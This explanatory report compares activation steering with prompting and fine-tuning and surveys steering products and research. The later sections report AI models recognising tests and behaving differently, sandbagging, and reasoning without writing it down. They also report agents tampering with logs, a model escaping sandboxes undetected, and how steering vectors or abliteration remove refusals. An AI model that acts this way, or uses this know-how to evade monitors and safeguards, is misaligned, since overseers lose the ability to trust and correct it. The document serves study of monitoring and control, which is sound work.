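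In one test of long conversations, steering outlasted a system prompt only when the steering vector was very good. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, built vectors that leave out directions along which other concepts, such as topic or writing style, also vary. They then held 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B on five concepts and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept. Over the conversations, that share fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 93% to 80% with their steering method. With the ordinary difference-of-averages vector, it fell from 36% to 10% because the model began repeating itself.

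A customer of a closed model can partly make up for this drift by repeating the instruction later in the conversation (Claude, for example, accepts system messages mid-conversation), though this isn't necessary with a fine-tuned model.

Prompting and steering also differ in how much work they take. Anyone who can write clearly can write a prompt and see the result within seconds. According to Ostermann and colleagues, a steering vector can work with as few as two contrasting pairs of prompts, but stable results take about 80 to 100. The user must then find the right layer and strength for each model.

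### Which behaviours a prompt covers

Prompting is strongest when the behaviour depends on knowledge or detailed instructions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B for several kinds of behaviour. When the model had to imitate public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. For stock characters, steering scored 67.1 and prompting 88.7. A vector can push a model towards a mood, but it can't easily supply the facts and habits of a particular person, which the model can recall when a prompt names that person. Nor can a vector easily supply the shop's refund policy, which the system prompt can state in full.

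For general dispositions the results are much closer, and steering sometimes wins. In the same comparison, steering scored 90.8 on personality traits and prompting 87.9. Xenos and colleagues found larger gaps on three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. Their steering method beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three, though prompting remained ahead on AxBench. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 80.3 on truthfulness and prompting 58.7, where the score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

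Their prompts were weak, however. The example they give only tells the model to focus on including the concept throughout its responses. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting for truthfulness scored 71.9, below the 79.5 the model scored with no instruction. A customer who tested several prompts would have dropped that one. Still, prompting could plausibly work poorly for truthfulness, since telling a model to be truthful doesn't help it identify its false beliefs.

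The researchers didn't steer any closed models in these comparisons, because outsiders can't access their activations. *What Can We Actually Steer?* includes the closed GPT-4.1, but only with prompting. Most of the models they steered have fewer than 10 billion weights and date from 2024 or 2025. Current flagship models follow instructions far better, which should shrink steering's advantage in controlling tone and personality. Better instruction-following may not help much with other difficulties, such as adjusting how strongly a trait appears.

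Prompting therefore already gives customers most of the control over tone, topic, format, language and character that steering could, and often works better. Fine-tuning, where a host still offers it, can make these changes persistent. Without steering, customers lose continuous control over the strength of a behaviour and the extra accuracy that comes from adding steering to a good prompt. They also have no reliable way to prompt a model out of a behaviour that it won't change on request.

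## Why steering has stayed with open models and researchers

Two companies have offered steering to customers. Anthropic tried it on a closed model in 2024, and Goodfire sold it on open-weight models from the end of that year. Neither offer became a lasting product. Some of the explanations come from the companies and others from outsiders.

### Golden Gate Claude and the steering beta

In May 2024 Anthropic published research that identified millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. Anthropic turned that feature up and let the public chat with the altered model for 24 hours. When someone asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge in fog.

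Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* contrasts steering with a system prompt, which would only tell the model to pretend, and with fine-tuning, which turns one black box into another. Anthropic called steering a precise and "surgical" change, and wrote that the same technique could adjust features related to dangerous code, crime and deception.

Anthropic then invited developers to apply for a Beta Steering API. Accepted developers could steer a subset of Claude's features and received documentation and example code. They had to agree not to use steering in production systems or customer-facing apps, to cause harm, or to bypass Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor their use and withdraw access at any time. The shop could have experimented with a formality feature but not sent customers letters written with it.

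Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced what the testers built or when the beta ended. As of December 2026, no provider appears to offer steering on a closed model to ordinary customers.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

A few months after the demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured how well feature steering worked. Researchers steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20, and gave the model multiple-choice tests of knowledge, social bias and political opinion.

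For all 29 features, steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The table shows some of the effects within it.

| Feature | What the test measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Age bias | −17% |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Disability bias | −7% |
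| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

The figures for "Multiple perspectives and balance" compare a strength of 5 with no steering, and the others compare 5 with −5.

Steering clearly changed the model's answers, but the features' labels did not reliably predict how. Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature made the model score as more biased, perhaps because it began to interpret everything in terms of gender. The pro-life feature affected answers about immigration more than the immigration feature did. A label describes the text that activates a feature, and Anthropic points out that turning the feature up won't necessarily have a matching effect.

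Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories of the main bias test, although the neutrality feature may have slightly lowered accuracy.

Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that anyone deploying a steered model would first need to evaluate it carefully. In a preliminary comparison on the two political topics, prompting was about as precise as steering. Anthropic doesn't connect the study with the beta, but the study is the closest it has come to publicly explaining why it hasn't turned steering into a product.

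The study covered only 29 features out of millions on a single model, and it steered the user's question as well as the reply, which may have added side effects. But *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found side effects in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Steering made the model refuse more harmless requests and do worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a test question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

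### The end of Ember

Goodfire started with fewer obstacles than Anthropic's testers because it ran open-weight models on its own servers and wanted customers to use steering in real products. Its November 2024 paper, *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, argues that a company with ten groups of customers could adjust conciseness and technical detail for each group instead of writing ten prompts. A customer service agent could also offer bigger discounts when a feature indicated that the customer was angry. Goodfire accepted that developers should still fine-tune a model to teach it new facts.

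Ember followed a month later, with Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. According to Goodfire, early users included the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. An "Auto Steer" mode found suitable features and strengths from a short description, so customers didn't have to search through the list. Ember was also used against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards. When a pattern of features suggested one, the software turned up the model's refusal feature.

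Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before the release, and it filtered customers' inputs and the model's outputs. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features. In January 2025 Goodfire also published the sparse autoencoders (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Anyone who could run the models could then steer them without Ember.

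By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated the API. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, gave a reason that month in a Latent Space podcast interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Deng said steering with the company's first API "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning", so Goodfire went back to research.

Deng's account is good evidence that steering lost on quality, because Goodfire had strong reasons to want it to succeed, but it isn't conclusive. Ember's customers had to use Llama to get steering, and some may have preferred a stronger model with ordinary prompts. Goodfire was also announcing a $150 million investment and a new focus on using interpretability during training, which made it easier to describe its first API as an early stage it had moved past.

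Rakuten stayed on as a customer for a different purpose. It uses Goodfire's software to find personal information in user queries, so that it doesn't pass that information on to outside companies. The software only needs to read a model's activations to do this. Building the detector still had practical difficulties, because Goodfire couldn't train it on real customers' data and it had to work on individual tokens in both English and Japanese.

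### Goedecke's argument and the reply

In May 2026, software engineer Sean Goedecke asked why ChatGPT and Claude Code have no panel of sliders for adjusting the model. Goedecke calls steering a "middle class" idea, because the big labs don't need it when they can train a model to behave as they want, and ordinary users can't do it through an API that doesn't give them activations. Users could have steered open-weight models, but Goedecke argues that until recently none was strong enough to be worth the trouble.

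Even people with access to a model's activations would often have little reason to steer them, because a prompt changes the activations too, and a writer can adjust its wording very finely. Someone who wants longer answers, for example, can ask for them.

Goedecke then looks for jobs that a prompt can't do, and considers making a model more intelligent. Users once began prompts with "you are an expert", but current models behave like experts by default, so the phrase no longer helps. Goedecke doubts that a steering vector could raise a model's ability either, because a direction for something as complex as intelligence might amount to nearly all of the model's weights. If someone replaced GPT-2's activations at every layer with those of a much stronger model of the same architecture, the answers would improve, but only because the stronger model would be producing them.

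The other candidate is compression. A model that has read a large codebase must hold some knowledge of it in its activations, and a vector that captured this knowledge would save the tokens needed to reread the code. Goedecke expects this to fail too, because the knowledge is probably complex enough to need fine-tuning, and companies that have fine-tuned models on their own code have mostly been disappointed. The difference in size supports his doubt, since a vector for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B takes up 16 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of plain text, while a large codebase takes up many megabytes.

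Goedecke's claim about prompting agrees with Deng's account and with the AxBench scores of Wu and colleagues. His claim about training is plausible, but he makes it from outside the labs, and he invites readers who work there to write to him if they have tried steering to improve a model's abilities. The training claim also explains only why a provider doesn't steer its own products, since a customer who can't train the newest models would have more use for steering.

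Strong open-weight models arrived late, which helps explain why hobbyists and small companies did so little with steering. It doesn't explain the choices of the closed providers, which had strong models of their own all along.

Commenters on the forum Hacker News replied to Goedecke's essay that steering can change behaviour that a developer has trained into a model, which prompts often can't. Their main example was refusal. Developers train models to refuse certain requests however a user words them, so rewording a request often fails. A user with access to the model's activations can instead find the direction associated with refusal and suppress it.

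Users of open-weight models already do something similar called abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model can no longer write to the refusal direction. DwarfStar 4's creator, antirez, argued in a comment that changing the weights can damage a model's abilities more than steering does, because users can turn steering on only when they need it. Goedecke added the comment to his essay and said it made sense to him.

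The reply refutes the claim that prompts can do nearly everything steering can, but it doesn't show that steering is the only alternative, since fine-tuning can also remove refusals. Steering's advantages over fine-tuning would then be that it is easy to switch off and perhaps less harmful to the model, though antirez offered no measurements of the harm in the exchange that Goedecke reports. The reply also makes a commercial steering service on a closed model look less likely, because Anthropic made its beta testers promise to avoid the clearest case in which steering beats prompting.

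### Serving many customers

Steering a reply takes very little computation, and the vLLM plugins let a server apply different vectors to different customers in one batch. Goodfire reported that turning up the refusal feature during a jailbreak didn't affect speed or cost. Deng and her colleague Mark Bissell also described a live demonstration on the trillion-weight Kimi K2, which can run on eight GPUs. Bissell turned up a feature for Gen Z slang while the model was searching a codebase for a bug. Its reasoning and answers filled with slang, but it kept using its tools correctly. Bissell called the demonstration hasty and fragile, but it shows that size alone doesn't prevent steering.

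The provider's harder work comes before a customer makes a request. Anthropic tested 29 features at nine strengths, so each test covered 261 versions of the model. Offering 1,000 features at the same strengths would mean testing 9,000 versions. Even inside the company, researchers had to estimate the model's answers from ten samples per question, because more samples would have taken too much computation and reading the probabilities directly would have taken significant engineering work. Features are also specific to one model, so a provider would have to find, label and test them again for each release, sometimes within two months.

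A smaller difficulty is that steering can interfere with caching. If steering applies to the prompt, as it did in Anthropic's study, the stored computations are valid for only one vector at one strength. A shop that changed its formality setting from 0.5 to 0.6 would pay full price again to process its twenty example letters. The provider could avoid this by steering only the reply.

These costs would make steering more expensive than its simple formula suggests, and a provider that expects little demand may not think it worth offering. But Goodfire ran such a service, and Deng blamed its results rather than the difficulty of operating it.

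### Copying and safeguards

Providers worry about rivals copying their models by distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that a company distilling its own model often trains the smaller model on the larger one's inner activations, while outsiders who copy a model without permission usually have only its outputs. The Forum adds that companies typically hide a model's full reasoning from users, and that attackers try to extract it because it makes especially useful training data.

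A model's outputs alone are already valuable to competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, to train on Claude's answers. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Companies running such campaigns reach Claude through resellers that spread the requests over networks of fraudulent accounts.

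Activations would give someone trying to copy a model far more data per request than text does. A token chosen from a list of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. The activations for that token at one layer of Llama 3.3 70B are 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits, some 7,700 times as much. Much of this is redundant, but it still contains information about how the model arrived at the token. No provider appears to have publicly given copying as its reason for withholding activations, so this motive is inferred from how companies distill their own models.

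It is a good reason not to return activations, but a weaker reason not to offer steering. Customers of Anthropic's beta and of Ember could turn a feature up or down without downloading the model's full activations. A provider could even let the shop upload formal and informal letters, compute the vector on its own servers, and give the shop only a control for the vector's strength. The shop would see only steered text, which would reveal a little about the model's insides, but much less than the activations would.

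Steering could also weaken safeguards, and the companies have been more open about this risk. Anthropic prohibited testers from steering around Claude's ethical training, and Goodfire filtered its features, so both evidently expected some people to try to bypass safeguards. Offering only features that seem harmless is an incomplete defence, because Anthropic's results show that a feature can have effects that aren't apparent from its label. If a pro-life feature can change answers about immigration, a cheerfulness feature might weaken refusals, and the provider would have to test it at every strength on offer to find out.

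Uploaded steering vectors would be harder to check than fine-tuning data, because a moderator can read training examples before a job runs but can't tell what a list of 8,192 numbers does by reading it. The provider could compare the vector with known directions, such as the one for refusal, or test the steered model on harmful requests.

The safety risk can explain only part of this. OpenAI sold fine-tuning for years although training can also weaken safeguards, and it relied on screening and tests to limit the risk. Classifiers that run outside the model would also still work on steered replies. Weak demand probably makes the risk matter more, since a provider has little reason to take on a new risk for a feature that few customers would pay for.

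### Steering on personal computers

The newest push comes from people who run models themselves and need no provider's permission. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it trailed the best closed models by three to six months, according to the announcement quoted in *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026). The smaller V4 Flash is the model antirez's program was built to run. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a July update raised V4 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 61.8% to 82.7%.

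DwarfStar 4 has included steering almost from the start. DS4's *Directional Steering*, the program's guide to the feature, uses a slightly different formula from the one for formal letters:

h → h − s · (d · h) · d

Here d is a direction of length 1, s is the strength, and h is, by default, the output of the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. The program measures how much of d is already in h, then removes or adds a multiple of that amount. For example, if h = (1, 2, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then d·h = 2.2. Setting s = 1 gives (−0.32, 0.24, 2), which contains none of d, and setting s = −1 gives (2.32, 3.76, 2), which contains twice as much of d as before. If h contains none of d, the formula leaves it unchanged, whereas adding a fixed vector would still change it.

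The guide's example controls the length of answers. The user supplies 100 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for the same information once tersely and once in detail. The program uses these to build one direction for each of the model's 43 layers. When asked why databases use indexes, the model wrote 136 words without steering, 67 with a strength of −1 and 140 with a strength of 1. On a question about DNS, the internet's address system, a strength of 2 lengthened the answer from 44 words to 171. Strengths of −2 or −3 could make the model repeat itself.

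Goedecke calls this a toy example, because a user could just ask the model for a short answer. But antirez wrote in May that steering had let him use a language model "with more freedom" for the first time, and that AI is too important to exist only as a service that companies provide.

Goedecke allowed six months, until November 2026, for developments in steering to prove him wrong. The tools had improved by then. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) presents an open-source IBM library that combines several ways of controlling a model. Neuronpedia, a site where researchers explore features, lists sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss, and Alibaba has published a set for its own Qwen models. Goedecke had wondered whether each popular open-weight model would soon get a library of features to amplify, and for researchers this has partly happened.

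Everyday use of steering has developed more slowly, and no widely used application seems to depend on it. Removing refusals remains the clearest example of something users can get from steering but not from a prompt. A later version of the documentation, *DwarfStar*, adds two larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2, and explains how a company could serve several employees from one machine with older graphics cards. Steering doesn't yet work with GLM 5.2.

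## Safety-relevant controls that closed-model users lack

A shop that uses a model only to write polite letters can do without steering, but one that lets the model issue refunds on its own also has to know how it behaves when nobody checks its work. The shop can't rely on asking the model. People with access to activations can check and restrain a model without relying on its answers, while customers of closed models have to use substitutes for these methods.

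### Testing a model that recognises tests

Before going live, the shop would test the refund assistant on made-up complaints. But the model may detect the test from an order number like 12345 or an unusually convenient chance to cheat, and behave better than it would with a real customer. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release and couldn't rule out evaluation awareness as a partial cause of the model's low deception rates (Fortune, 2025).

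A tester with access to activations can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. The tester builds a vector as the shop did for formality, but by contrasting texts that look like tests with texts from ordinary use, and subtracts it from the activations during the test. Features from a sparse autoencoder can serve the same purpose.

Anthropic suppressed some of Sonnet 4.5's internal features and observed how its behaviour changed. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training, and they were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. On tests where it had never misbehaved,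 it now did so roughly 8% of the time.

The increase could mean that the model had behaved well because it recognised the test, or that steering damaged its judgement. Testers can partly distinguish these explanations by steering with random vectors of the same length, which should cause similar damage without affecting the model's ability to recognise the test. Either way, the original 0% was weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seemed.

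Access to activations doesn't always make a test useful when the model recognises it. Anthropic chose not to report full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to a passage of the system card that Willison quotes.

Anthropic has kept studying the problem in later models. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so, then tested whether suppressing that recognition changed its behaviour. Anthropic reported in its card for Sonnet 5 that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

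The latest figures are higher but harder to interpret. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated behaviour test, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card includes almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or might take more risks because it believes nothing is real. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its analysis, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than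 the company believes.

The shop can make its tests more realistic instead. It could replay a thousand past complaints, with their original order records, against a copy of its order system that can't pay out money, then compare the results with the assistant's behaviour after launch. If the assistant broke the refund policy in none of the thousand tests but in 8 of the first thousand real cases, the shop would know that the tests had failed to predict its behaviour, but only after eight bad refunds. Telling the model that it isn't being tested is unlikely to help, since ordinary customers rarely say so.

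### Drawing out ability that a model withholds

Some models may perform below their ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. An ordinary steering vector is hard to build for a sandbagging model because it requires activations from the model doing its best, which the model doesn't provide.

*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) gets around this by using correct answers. It tests the method on four-option multiple-choice science questions. Suppose the model's logits for A, B, C and D are 2.0, 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and the right answer is C. The method keeps the wrong answers' current logits as their targets and sets the target for C 5 above the highest of them, at 9.0. It does this for up to 40 questions, then looks for a single vector x that moves all the logits towards their targets when added to the activations at one layer.

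The search takes 40 small steps. At each step, the method computes a table J, the Jacobian, which records how much every logit responds to a small change in each activation number. It then chooses the next change in x from:

J · Δx = Δz

Here Δz is the change in the logits that the step aims for. Forty labelled questions with four options each give 160 equations, while x has 3,584 numbers in the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B, so many different vectors would satisfy the equations. The smallest of these raised average accuracy to 92% on the 40 questions but only 61% on new ones, because it had fitted details of the 40 questions. Tan and colleagues did better by keeping only the five directions in activation space that affect the logits most, which gave 84% on the labelled questions and 85% on new ones.

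From x the method derives a direction w of length 1 and a target value τ. On new questions, it sets the activations' component along w to τ at every token:

h → h − (h·w)·w + τ·w

For h = (1, 2, 2), w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and τ = 3, h·w is 2.2, so the method adds (3 − 2.2)·w = 0.8·w to h and gets (1.48, 2.64, 2).

Tan and colleagues made two sandbagging versions of each of three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights. One version was instructed to answer incorrectly, and the other had an adapter that made it answer incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password. The table shows the average accuracy of the six models with 40 labelled questions, all from ARC-Easy. OpenBookQA is a separate set of questions used to test whether the gain carries over.

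| | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging model | 0.05 | |
| Activation Flow | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on the same 40 answers | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Model without the lock | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuning was slightly better, but it trained about 10 million parameters in Qwen, compared with 3,584 for Activation Flow. A vector that small can hardly teach a model science, so the gain is good evidence that the model already had the ability. Activation Flow did worst against fine-tuning on Mistral 7B with the instruction to answer incorrectly, scoring 0.69 to fine-tuning's 0.88. But it scored 0.72 and 0.82 on two models where a vector from honest activations had failed almost completely. In one case, a single labelled question raised the score from 0.04 to 0.59.

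These models were easy to catch, however. Random guessing on four options gives 0.25, so a tester with a text-only API could tell from a score of 0.05 that a model knows the answers and avoids them. A more careful sandbagging model would aim for a believable, mediocre score. The method also needs questions with known answers, and Tan and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions, not on the long tasks that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

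Customers of a closed model could get nearly the same result from hosted fine-tuning, but the host doesn't offer it for its newest models. For those, customers can only improve their prompts, for example by adding worked examples or asking for the model's best effort. Better prompts may recover an ability the model merely failed to use, but they are less likely to reveal one it deliberately hides. This gap is probably acceptable for the shop, but it is more serious for an outside researcher who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

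### Probes, and steering only when they fire

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. It computes a score such as:

p = σ(w·h + b)

As in preference tuning, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b so that p is high on examples with some property and low on examples without it. Suppose the shop trains a probe to detect invented order details and gets w = (1, 0, 1) and b = −2. Activations of (1, 2, 2) give a score of σ(1) = 0.73, and activations of (2, 1, 3) give σ(3) = 0.95. With the threshold at 0.9, only the second set of activations raises an alarm.

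The server can compute this for every token at almost no cost. It can then use the alarm to decide when to steer:

h → h − α·v if p > 0.9, and h otherwise

With v = (0.5, 0, 1) and α = 1, the second example becomes (1.5, 1, 2), which scores 0.82, and the first stays the same. The vector v can differ from w, and building the two separately is safer because linear probes steered poorly in AxBench.

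Conditional steering makes false alarms less harmful. Suppose the shop's assistant writes 100,000 replies, 100 of them with invented details, and the probe flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 bad replies and 999 good ones. Blocking every flagged reply would discard about eleven good replies for each bad one. Steering the flagged replies slightly might make the 999 good ones a little clumsier, but the shop could still send them. Goodfire's Ember used conditional steering against jailbreaks.

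In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at every layer, combined the results, and compared them with GPT-4o reading the text. On one test of hallucinated answers, their best probe was right 93.8% of the time and GPT-4o 65.2%. Plain logistic regression, combined across layers in the same way, reached 93.5%. On another hallucination test, the probe scored 68.4% and GPT-4o 66.9%. On a test of truthfulness, probes on the 8-billion-weight Llama didn't beat GPT-4o, but probes on the 70-billion-weight version did.

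The large gap on the first test partly reflects unequal conditions, since the probe learned from about 12,000 labelled examples and GPT-4o had only a prompt. Llama was reading text that the benchmark supplied, so the shop could copy this set-up with a closed model by passing each reply through a small open-weight model and probing that model's activations. This wouldn't show whether the closed model "knew" that its reply was false, because that information is in the closed model's own activations.

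Probes on a model's own activations aren't fully reliable either. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. In AISI's sandbagging research, deception probes did well at first, while a monitor that read text got worse as tasks became harder. The probes also got worse on larger models and harder tasks.

Providers use such tools themselves. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic identified features for concepts such as deception, distress and cheating on the training reward. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card, the company regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training, picked out those in the top 1% for a feature, and grouped and filtered them to find worrying behaviour. Customers can't do the same with their own traffic.

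### Keeping a model in character

A model's character can shift during fine-tuning, as in emergent misalignment, or during a long conversation. Two lines of work use activations to measure and limit the shift.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) derives a steering vector from a trait's name and a short description. A language model uses these to write pairs of opposite system prompts, such as one that asks for flattery and one that forbids it, and questions likely to bring out the trait. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations of the replies under the two kinds of prompt. The paper tested three traits (evil, flattery and making things up) on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The position of the activations along the vector just before a reply began predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.83. Much of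 this correlation came from differences between system prompts that openly encouraged or discouraged the trait, so subtle shifts would be harder to predict.

The distance fine-tuning moved a model along one of these vectors correlated with the change in its behaviour, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. Subtracting the vector after training reduced the unwanted trait but could lower general ability. Chen and colleagues got better results by adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards. If the added vector already makes the activations lean towards flattery, for example, the training examples put less pressure on the weights to move that way. A company that fine-tuned an open-weight model on misleading sales calls could use this method to limit how much the model learned to mislead. Customers of a hosted service can only clean the data and test the result, although the host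 could apply the method for them.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations while Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B played 275 characters. They found that the main direction of variation separated roles close to the usual helpful assistant from roles far from it. Conversations about coding kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI tended to move them away from it. Models that had moved away were more likely to give harmful answers.

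The remedy, activation capping, acts only when the activations fall below a floor τ along the axis a:

h → h − min(h·a − τ, 0) · a

If a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the floor τ is 2, then h = (1, 2, 2) gives h·a = 2.2, which is above the floor, so the method leaves h unchanged. For h = (1, 0, 2), h·a is 0.6, so the method adds 1.4·a to get (1.84, 1.12, 2), which is on the floor. The axis a serves as both the probe that measures h and the steering vector that changes it. Capping roughly halved harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks, with little or no loss on tests of ability.

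A customer of a closed model can repeat the system prompt during a long conversation, end the conversation after a set number of turns, or start a new one from a summary. These measures take little effort, and the shop's complaint conversations rarely run long enough to need more. A company that offers an AI companion has a harder problem, because its users want long, emotional conversations, the kind in which models drifted most.

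### Provider settings and outside classifiers

Providers do offer some safety controls. Google's Gemini API lets developers choose how strictly a filter blocks harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, though some protections, such as those for children, cannot be turned off. Claude's refusal categories let a customer's software handle a cybersecurity refusal differently from a biology one.

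Some customers can also get looser safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

These settings mainly guard against misuse by the person typing and do little about a model that misbehaves towards the customer who deployed it. If the refund assistant quietly approved payments above the limit, a biology filter would not detect it. The shop needs its own rules and classifiers for that. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025, makes this easier because the customer can write a policy in plain language and have the model judge text against it. It can catch violations that are visible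 in a reply or in a request to the order system. A hard limit in the payment software is better still because it applies whatever the model does.

### Why visible reasoning is becoming less dependable

Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, is the closest substitute for looking inside the model. A monitor, usually another language model, can search that text for plans to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this a promising but fragile opportunity, because monitors miss some misbehaviour and developers could make monitoring less effective by how they train their models.

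It has weakened since. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems was likely to change. AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were declining, some faster than AISI had expected.

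Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI measured this with maths problems rated by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. Without written steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave explicit instructions in these tests, so the results show what models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

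AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The model refused in 64% of its runs. When it did attempt to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If refusals were spread evenly across sandboxes, undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

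That test resembles an ordinary customer's situation. A shop that sees at most a summary of its assistant's reasoning has to judge the assistant mostly by its actions and replies. The shop has an advantage over AISI's monitor because it can restrict the assistant to a few simple actions, such as looking up an order and proposing a refund.

Visible reasoning can also change when a model suspects that someone is reading it. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them about a monitor.

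Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Some of OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with their own logs, although they were open about this in their reasoning. METR found no evidence that any had altered its reasoning record.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the decline in monitorability to models becoming more capable. Base models that predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but it expects monitoring models through their written reasoning to get harder as they become more intelligent.

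AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but 凤凰网 reports that AISI sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself. If the trend continues, activations will become a more important source of evidence, and customers of closed models can't see them.

### The risk of internal access

Providers have a serious objection to offering these controls, because the same access also helps attackers. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* shows that one example can be enough to compute a vector that defeats a model's refusals. Each vector was optimized to make a chosen reply more or less likely. The best one made Gemma 2 2B comply with 96.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test. On Llama 3.1 8B, one vector reached 93.1%, while prefilling the start of the answer reached only 30%.

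The study also applied the technique to a model trained to choose harmful actions only when a prompt implied that nobody was watching. Subtracting one vector turned 83.4% of its harmful choices into harmless ones, and adding it turned 93.4% of its harmless choices into harmful ones. Anyone who can set the sign and strength of such a vector can use it to reduce harmful choices or increase them.

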